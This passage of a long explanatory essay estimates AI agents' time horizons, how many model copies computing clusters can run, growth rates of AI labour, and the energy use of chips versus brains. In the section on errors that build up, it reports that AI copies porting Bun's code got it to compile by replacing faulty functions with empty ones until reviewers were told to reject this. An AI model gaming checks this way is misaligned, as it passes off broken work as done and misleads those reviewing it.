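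The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In March, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

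The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

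Horizons are much shorter on everyday work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. So the agents can handle perhaps a morning's work inside OpenAI about half the time, compared with a week's work on METR's tasks. METR's results are weaker where success depends on judgement. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

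### Errors that build up

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a machine that nobody is watching. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, and has a horizon of 40 hours. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/40}$$

It would finish a month's work (160 hours) only 6% of the time. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the task could be no longer than 13 hours, and for 99%, no longer than 35 minutes.

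Real results may be worse than this simple model predicts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models fell short on real office work. Hong tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

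A model can make many mistakes in a long run and still finish if something catches them. Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, and Bun's tests make about a million checks. Such checks are why the most impressive long runs have been in mathematics and software. At one point in the Bun port, the copies got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule against such workarounds to the reviewers' instructions, and the copies stopped using them within hours.

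### What keeps the machine waiting

Agents run out of context on long jobs. If 10,000 agents wrote equal shares of the output in the Navier–Stokes run, each produced about 13 million tokens. An agent with room for a million would have had to clear its context a dozen times, keeping only notes or a summary. Each clearing loses detail, much as a change of shift does. Sumner made good use of cleared contexts by showing reviewers only the changed code, so that the author's reasoning could not influence them.

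Machines also break down. One slow search froze the disk on Sumner's server for minutes at a time, and the server ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Within two minutes of the first full start, copies were undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to stop them and change their instructions. Saving work limits the damage from a crash, but a person or a program still has to restart the run.

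Even when everything works, copies wait for tools. According to Willison, the port took 690 million output tokens. Over 11 days that is about 730 a second, which nine copies could produce by writing nonstop at 80 tokens a second, yet up to 64 were running. They spent the rest of their time reading, waiting for compilers and tests, or sitting idle between stages. Waiting also shrinks the advantage over people, who can leave a test running overnight. If the 1,000-hour project also needed 200 hours of experiments, a person could run them at night and still finish in 175 days. The fast machine would need 12.5 days instead of 4.2, so its speed advantage would fall from 42 times to 14 times.

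The longest waits may be for people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If a copy needs a human decision after every eight hours of work and someone starts it at nine in the morning, it stops at five, when the office empties, and waits until the next morning. It therefore works the same 40 hours a week as the staff. The operator can use the chips for other work overnight, but the project makes no progress.

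Companies can put reviewers on shifts or let software do more of the checking. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, used hundreds of agents to convert a program into 165,000 lines of another language over a weekend. Agents also checked the code for faults in three rounds. A weekend lasts 64 hours from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, which is more than a week and a half of office time.

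## How many copies the available computers can run

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and its chips could have run far more. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model already has the hardware to run a very large number of copies.

A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes. In training, the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about another 4*N*. Training on *D* tokens therefore costs about 6*ND* operations. If a cluster of chips finishes the job in *T* seconds, it performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second, and at that pace it can run the finished model at

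$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

The number of tokens per second that a training cluster can process when running its finished model doesn't depend on the model's size. A bigger model takes more computation to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a bigger cluster. If the cluster trained the model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, it can run the model at 3*D*/*T* tokens per second, because training takes three times as much computation per token as running. Leading models train on trillions of tokens within months, so this rate is millions of tokens per second.

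### From GPT-4 to a hundred million researchers

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 its training cluster could run in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Davidson assumed that training took four months, or about ten million seconds, which implies that the cluster ran at about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. He also assumed that OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rule, which says that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. On these assumptions, GPT-4 has about 500 billion parameters, was trained on 10 trillion tokens and needs 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token to run. The cluster could then process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

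Davidson chose ten tokens a second so that one copy of a later model would equal one researcher, assuming each token was as useful as a tenth of a second of the researcher's thought. Davidson also assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before, which raises the number of copies to 3 million and then 30 million. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. OpenAI could instead run a tenth as many copies ten times as fast, if its hardware allowed that speed.

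In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used prices to estimate an even larger number. The estimate was based on an expected fleet of tens of millions of A100-class chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At GPT-4's 2024 price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the fleet could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, so this output would equal that of some 200 million researchers working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips were used for experiments.

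### The same calculation with 2026 figures

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI, although developers may have trained larger models without publishing the numbers. Grok 4's run used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4's, well short of the hundredfold step Davidson imagined for each generation. With Davidson's other assumptions unchanged, Grok 4 would have 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion training tokens. Its cluster could run 1.2 million copies at ten tokens a second, or about 150,000 at the 80 tokens a second typical of leading models today. The number of copies grew only fourfold because, under the Chinchilla rule, some of the extra training compute goes into a larger model, so the number of copies increases with the square root of training compute.

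The rule fits current models only roughly. Many of them use a small part of their parameters for each token, so they need less compute to run than their size suggests. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. Developers also now use a lot of training compute to let models practise tasks, and 6*ND* is a poor estimate of that compute.

The number of copies can also be estimated from the hardware. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a chip can serve by replaying real coding sessions and adding agents until they no longer meet its speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results of 57.5 agents per GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, and 1.4 per H200, which has the H100's arithmetic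 speed but more memory.

If all of OpenAI's computing power came from H200s, it could serve about 2.4 million such agents at once. A GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the same computing power would take 680,000 GB300s, which could serve 39 million agents. OpenAI actually uses a mixture of chips, and its best models may need more computing power to run than the one in the test, so it is safer to argue from the lower figure.

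Future chips could run many more copies. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) base their estimate on projected shipments of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They found that the chips built from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye count only hours, and they note that the quality of agents' work varies.

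### How fast the number grows

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They consider this cautious, since some estimates of algorithmic progress are twice as high as theirs. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade, so each copy running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a given job at least fourfold a year. After six years, 10,000 agents would cost about as much to run as two or three do now.

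MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows 25-fold a year. They multiply a tenfold gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold increase in the hardware available for inference. The efficiency figure is based partly on falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate, so they conclude that AI labour is growing "more than 500x faster" than human labour.

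The difference looks bigger in percentages than in doubling times. At these rates, AI labour doubles every 2.6 months and human research every 18 years, a ratio of about 80. We also can't tell from the growth rate alone when AI will catch up, because something tiny can grow quickly for years before it matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about what happens once AI contributes about as much research as people do. If the trend continued, AI would contribute 25 times as much a year later.

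Their factor of 25 may count some progress twice, because cheaper chips help explain both why prices fall and why companies have more chips. Taking out Genewein and colleagues' factor of 1.5 for cheaper computing leaves about 17. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect effective training compute to grow only about fivefold a year over the next decade, as developers run into limits on power and other inputs. But their 25 leaves out the option of using the extra compute to make each AI smarter. It also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training, which could raise the factor to 75.

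Epoch AI's measurements of hardware show slower growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's figures show that the total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that growth will slow to 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their present rate.

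Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents the world's chips can serve grew by a factor of 4.6, while the chips' computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Running agents also takes memory and fast links between chips, so Li's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), includes both. Newer chips have improved a lot on both, though Epoch expects the growth to slow. Multiplying 4.6 by Genewein and colleagues' factor of 3 for better algorithms gives about 14, which is between their own estimate and MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

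Prices have fallen at a similar rate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on each of five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost 30 cents per question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate. But these prices are for abilities that AI already had, and the first model with a new ability may still be expensive.

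Suppose that a company's copies have just matched some human workforce. If the number of copies then grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches *k* times the workforce after

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

| What grows | Factor per year | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Hardware capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
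| Effective compute | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Copies that a fixed budget buys | 13 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| AI cognitive labour | 25 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Human research effort | 1.04 | 59 | 117 | 176 |

The actual wait depends on how much compute the first human-level AI needs. By Davidson's method, a company with 1,000 researchers and Grok 4's cluster could run 1.2 million copies, so it would pass the last column on the first day. If matching one researcher took a thousand times as much compute as Davidson assumed, the cluster could do the work of 1,200 researchers, and the company would need three years of tenfold annual growth to reach 1.2 million.

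### Memory and reading

Davidson pointed out that OpenAI's chips could not have held 300,000 sets of GPT-4's parameters, but many copies can share one set. Each copy still needs its own context, and the model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token in that context to avoid recalculating them.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the memory needed to run copies of Kimi K2.6. The model takes up 500 gigabytes, however many copies share it. Each copy's context adds about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and more than 4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, a length coding sessions easily reach. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold fewer than 5,000 of the longer contexts, or about 65 per chip. SemiAnalysis notes that operators have to move some stored contexts to slower memory and disks.

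Agents also read much more than they write. A rack of 72 GB200s, the GB300's predecessor, can do 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At 2*N* operations per token, it should process about 11 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI estimates that it would write only 400,000, mostly because it must also process input. Epoch AI assumed that the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, so the rack processes a total of 3.6 million tokens a second, about a third of the theoretical maximum. Chips reach roughly the same share in training. The formula 3*D*/*T* is therefore a fair guide to how many tokens a cluster can process, but it greatly overstates how many it can write.

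For all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, Epoch AI's estimates look like this:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at ten tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million |

Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input per request. The bottom row is probably too low for them, even on long jobs, because Epoch AI's model assumes that the whole context is processed again for every request. An agent whose context stays in memory has to process only new input, but it takes up 4 gigabytes of memory for as long as it works.

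### How many tokens make a worker

Davidson's ten tokens a second is six times Aschenbrenner's 100 a minute, and neither figure comes from a measurement. The Bun port provides a rough measurement, since copies of Claude wrote 690 million tokens to do what a small team would have needed a year for. If the team had four members working 1,800 hours each, that comes to about 27 tokens for every second of human work. Changing this one assumption reduces the number of people that Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour would replace from 200 million to about 10 million, which is still far more than all the world's AI researchers.

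The number of tokens also depends heavily on the kind of work. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Each step of an agent's work becomes input for the next, so long tasks use especially large numbers of tokens.

Companies already use tokens on this scale to assist employees rather than replace them. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. From this, Epoch AI estimates that they averaged about a million output tokens each per day, slightly more than one of Davidson's copies would produce in 24 hours. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7.

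Davidson's definition of expert-level AI requires every token to be worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought, so a system that reached expert results by having many weaker copies think for much longer would not qualify. Yet leading models now do much of their best work this way, with long chains of reasoning and copies that check one another. If the first human-level AI needed 100 times as many tokens as Davidson assumed, Grok 4's cluster could supply the work of 12,000 researchers instead of 1.2 million. That would still be a very large research staff if the copies could divide the work as well as people do.

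Stronger models may also cost more per token, and Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that much useful work will require them. In their example of cyber-defence, attackers and defenders both use more AI as it gets cheaper, and neither side can safely use the weaker model. Growth in effective compute would then go into keeping up with the other side, and the number of copies would rise much less than the hardware trend implies.

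### Customers and the next model

A company that trains a human-level AI will also need computers to serve its customers and train its next model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. But the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has the total for all providers, though small models process some of these tokens. Anthropic has already reduced customers' usage allowances at peak hours.

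The leading developers also control only a minority of the world's AI computing power, though they have been buying a larger share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the computing power of new chips. Once these developers have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres.

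The number of research copies would be small only if customers used nearly all the chips. If OpenAI set aside a tenth of its computing power for its own research, it could still run between 240,000 and 3.9 million agents like those in Artificial Analysis' test. It would have good reason to set aside more if a copy's research was worth more to the company than customers would pay for the same chips.

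OpenAI's researchers are already using more of this capacity. The value of their coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, is doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A year of monthly doublings would increase it 4,096-fold, which neither new chips nor better algorithms could supply at current rates. Well before then, growth would have to slow or the company would have to take chips away from customers.

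Developers could also end up with more computing power than customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing power built through 2027 served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall before most of the chips sat idle, but a developer with capacity it could not sell could cheaply run more copies on its own research.

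## The brain's twenty watts and the power AI uses

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, puts a resting adult's oxygen consumption at 250 millilitres a minute, of which the brain uses 49. Each millilitre of oxygen releases about 20 joules from food, so the whole body runs on roughly 84 watts and the brain on 16. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a slightly higher figure for an adult brain, about 415 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts. Authors writing about AI and energy assume anything from 10 to 25 watts, but the choice hardly matters because other quantities in their calculations are uncertain by factors of thousands.

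*The restless brain* reports that a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so the brain uses about as much energy when a person daydreams as when they prove a theorem.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the brain's twenty watts. Legg's comparison of a brain with a data centre suggests that intelligence needs little power, so a data centre drawing millions of times as much could far surpass a brain. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that computers are so much less energy-efficient than brains that a superintelligence would need at least 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Which conclusion is right depends on how much calculation a brain does and how much energy a chip uses to do the same.

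### How much a brain computes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for it.

Carlsmith puts the most trust in a method that counts signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what one signal does, the whole brain needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. A second method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already do, such as early vision, and scales up the software's computing needs to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this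 method less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how typical it is of the rest of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10%. These are his personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also assumes a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

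In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for a lower figure and considers 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second more than enough. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. Copying the brain's signals one by one is like simulating the calculator, so software that used the brain's methods directly should need far less computation. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of 2023 could run a human-level mind at human speed, once people had spent a few years improving the software. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, three thousand times Byrnes' figure.

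### Operations per joule

The B300, the processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems, does about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists 58,300 of them at Meta's site in Aiken, with a power capacity of 129 megawatts. That is 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers' power, so each chip does about 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. The table compares this with a 20-watt brain.

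| FLOP per second to match a brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | More efficient | Power a B300 system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Chip, 4.5 times | 4.4 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | Brain, 22 times | 440 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Brain, 2,200 times | 44 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Brain, 22 million times | 440 megawatts |

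The brain is more energy-efficient than the chip across most of Carlsmith's plausible range, except at the low end, where the chip is. The chip's figure is a maximum, and chips reach about a third of it when they serve language models. However, many models now use 4-bit numbers, which triple the number of operations and roughly make up the difference.

Chips use most of their energy to move data. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. Brains also use more energy for communication than for computing, and *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate of about 35 times as much in the human cortex. But a synapse stores and uses its strength in the same place, so the brain never has to fetch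 that value from elsewhere.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about AI hardware, calculates how much energy a network as big as the brain would use to fetch data from memory. He finds that moving 10<sup>15</sup> bits three centimetres from memory to processor takes almost 3 kilojoules. A network that did this 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts, as much power as 15,000 brains, before it calculated anything. If a thousand copies shared each fetch, as customers of a language model do, each copy would use 300 watts. An AI therefore comes closest to the brain's energy efficiency when many copies run together.

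### What a 946-megawatt site can run

Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, at 946 megawatts until late November 2026, when it revised the estimate to 1,246 megawatts. The site figures below use the earlier estimate and would be about a third higher with the new one. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

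A supply of 946 megawatts would power 47 million brains at 20 watts each. One can calculate how many AI copies it would power from estimates of the brain's computing power or from the speeds of existing models. The first method uses the site's computing power, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. The second assumes that the site consists entirely of B300s, about 430,000 of them. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, with each copy writing 35 tokens a second, about ten times as fast as people talk.

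| What the site runs | Number | Watts each |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains | 47 million | 20 |
| Brain equivalents at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second | 220 million | 4 |
| Brain equivalents at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second | 2.2 million | 430 |
| Brain equivalents at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | 22,000 | 43,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, reading 8,000 tokens per 1,000 written | 72 million | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6, reading 25,000 tokens per 1,000 written | 22 million | 44 |
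| Kimi K2.6, reading 128,000 tokens per 1,000 written | 1.8 million | 520 |

In Artificial Analysis' test, one GB300 served 57.5 coding agents, which works out to 25 million agents at 38 watts each. A copy of a good current model therefore uses about as much power as one or two brains, except on jobs with very long contexts.

The first human-level AI may need much more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, which is not human-level. If it needed a hundred times as much as Kimi does on typical coding work, the site could run about 220,000 copies, each using 4.4 kilowatts. That one site would still have ten times as many copies as there are experts in Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence.

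The power figures are approximate too. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They measure capacity, which a site may not always use in full, and they leave out cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40% at peak.

### Energy per finished task

Comparisons of power use leave out how long a person or an AI takes to do a task. They also tend to make people look more energy-efficient per task than they are, because they count only the brain's power use.

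A brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of work. But an employee works only about 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the brain uses power during all of them, which comes to 97 watt-hours per hour worked. Counting the whole body, at an average of 100 watts, a little above the resting rate, raises this to about 490. If each employee's share of the office, with its heating, lights and computers, uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that adds another 1,100 watt-hours. The total is then 1.6 kilowatt-hours per hour worked, or 80 times what the brain alone uses in that hour. Farming, cooking and commuting would add more.

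Kimi K2.6 uses about 1.25 joules per token it writes when it reads 25 tokens for each one written, and about 15 joules when it reads 128. The Bun port, in which copies of Claude wrote 690 million tokens, illustrates the energy use of a large job. The human figures again assume a team of four.

| What counts towards the total | Kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Four people's brains, in working hours only | 144 |
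| Their whole bodies for a year | 3,500 |
| Their bodies and offices for a year | 11,500 |
| AI copies at 1.25 joules per token | 240 |
| AI copies at 15 joules per token | 2,900 |

The AI used 1.7 to 20 times as much energy as the engineers' brains, but only 2 to 25% as much as their bodies and offices. The weak point in this estimate is the energy per token, since Anthropic hasn't published a figure for Claude, which may be much bigger than Kimi. At ten times Kimi's rate, the port would have used between 20% and 250% as much energy as the team and its offices. The comparison also counts the four engineers' energy as saved, although they would have kept eating and heating their homes whoever did the work.

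The Navier–Stokes proof took far more tokens, about 130 billion. At Kimi's energy use per token, generating them would take between 45 and 540 megawatt-hours, which is what 16 to 190 employees and their offices use in a year. Even the upper figure is modest for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Results like these depend on how many tokens a job takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post that estimates energy demand from the amount of human labour AI might replace, singles out tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured. If jobs take few tokens, energy may limit AI very little.

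### Raising a person and training a model

In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known comparison between raising a human and training an AI model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that he was asked about the energy demands of training large models and replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair, bleats Sam Altman* reports that he also wanted to count human evolution, and thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He thought it fairer to compare a trained model with a grown person, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

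The remarks drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. One good objection is that people will raise and feed children whether or not AI models are trained, so a power grid has to supply the training run on top of everything else. Altman's answer therefore does little to address concerns about the grid, but it raises the separate question of whether a capable mind takes more energy to produce in a data centre than in a family.

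A brain running at twenty watts for twenty years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because children's brains use more energy than adults' brains. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain's rate of glucose use reaches twice the adult level at age three or four and stays there until about nine. At 100 watts, the whole body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, though this estimate is a little high because small children's bodies use less energy than adults' do.

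Training takes far more energy. According to *Exploring subthreshold processing for next-generation TinyAI*, GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and GPT-4 more than 50,000, enough to raise about 74 and 2,900 people respectively. But a model trains once for all its copies, while each person has to learn everything separately. Davidson estimates that GPT-4's training cluster could run 300,000 copies, so each copy's share of the training energy was about 170 kilowatt-hours, a hundredth of what it takes to raise one person. If failed runs and experiments made the total ten times as large, each copy's share would still be only a tenth of what it takes to raise a person.

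However, a person uses their education for longer than a developer uses a model. Spread over a forty-year career, 17.5 megawatt-hours comes to about 240 watt-hours per hour worked. The equivalent for a model replaced after a year of nonstop use is about 19 watt-hours, or 190 with the tenfold allowance for experiments, which is close to the human figure.

Adding the energy used by evolution to the human side, as Altman suggested, wouldn't make AI look much more efficient by comparison, because language models also depend on evolution: they learn from what people have written.

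### The physical limit

A computer that erases information has to give off some heat, however well its builders design it. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. For each erased bit it is

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time, for example whenever they add two numbers and keep only the sum.

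If the brain computes irreversibly, as ordinary computers do, the limit caps how much computation it can do. The cap is loose, and in notes that Open Philanthropy published, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. But he also finds it a useful answer to people who think the brain might be doing any amount of computation.

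How close the brain's energy use comes to Landauer's limit depends on which events count as computation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, makes two estimates. If each synapse performs 1.2 million operations a second, as in a detailed simulation, the brain uses about 17 times the minimum energy. If only spikes count, at roughly one bit each, the brain handles 10<sup>11</sup> bits a second and uses about 11 orders of magnitude more energy than the minimum. Sandberg's value for the limit at body temperature, 1.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, is too low by a factor of 2.3. Correcting it reduces the first figure to about seven and hardly changes the second.

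Cannell argues that the brain is near the limit of efficiency for any practical machine. If so, chips that match it will have used up most of their room for improvement. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than it could be, chips would still have a millionfold improvement ahead of them when they reached human level, and an intelligence explosion might achieve it quickly.

Cannell's argument starts from the Landauer limit, which applies only to a bit that comes out wrong half the time. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, some fifty times more. Sending a bit along a wire takes about another electronvolt per nanometre, and on that basis the brain's wiring needs about a watt. Synapses do something like multiplication with analog signals, and Cannell estimates that each multiplication at 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds between 0.1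 and 1 watt for the whole brain. The total is within roughly a factor of ten of the 10 watts that Cannell allows for the brain. Cannell puts graphics chips within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by LessWrong contributor DaemonicSigil, answers each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information requires no energy in principle, just as a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version.

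Cannell replied that the argument had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, the only kind anyone knows how to build, and agreed to say so more carefully. This settles most of the dispute about physics. The laws of thermodynamics allow machines vastly better than brains, but Cannell claims that engineers won't build them soon. The physicist David Wolpert supports Cannell's claim. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thinks that physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter, and that the brain's huge energy use gives reason to presume that evolution has made it very efficient. Jess Riedel, another physicist, was more sceptical about the brain's efficiency and thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*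 (2020).

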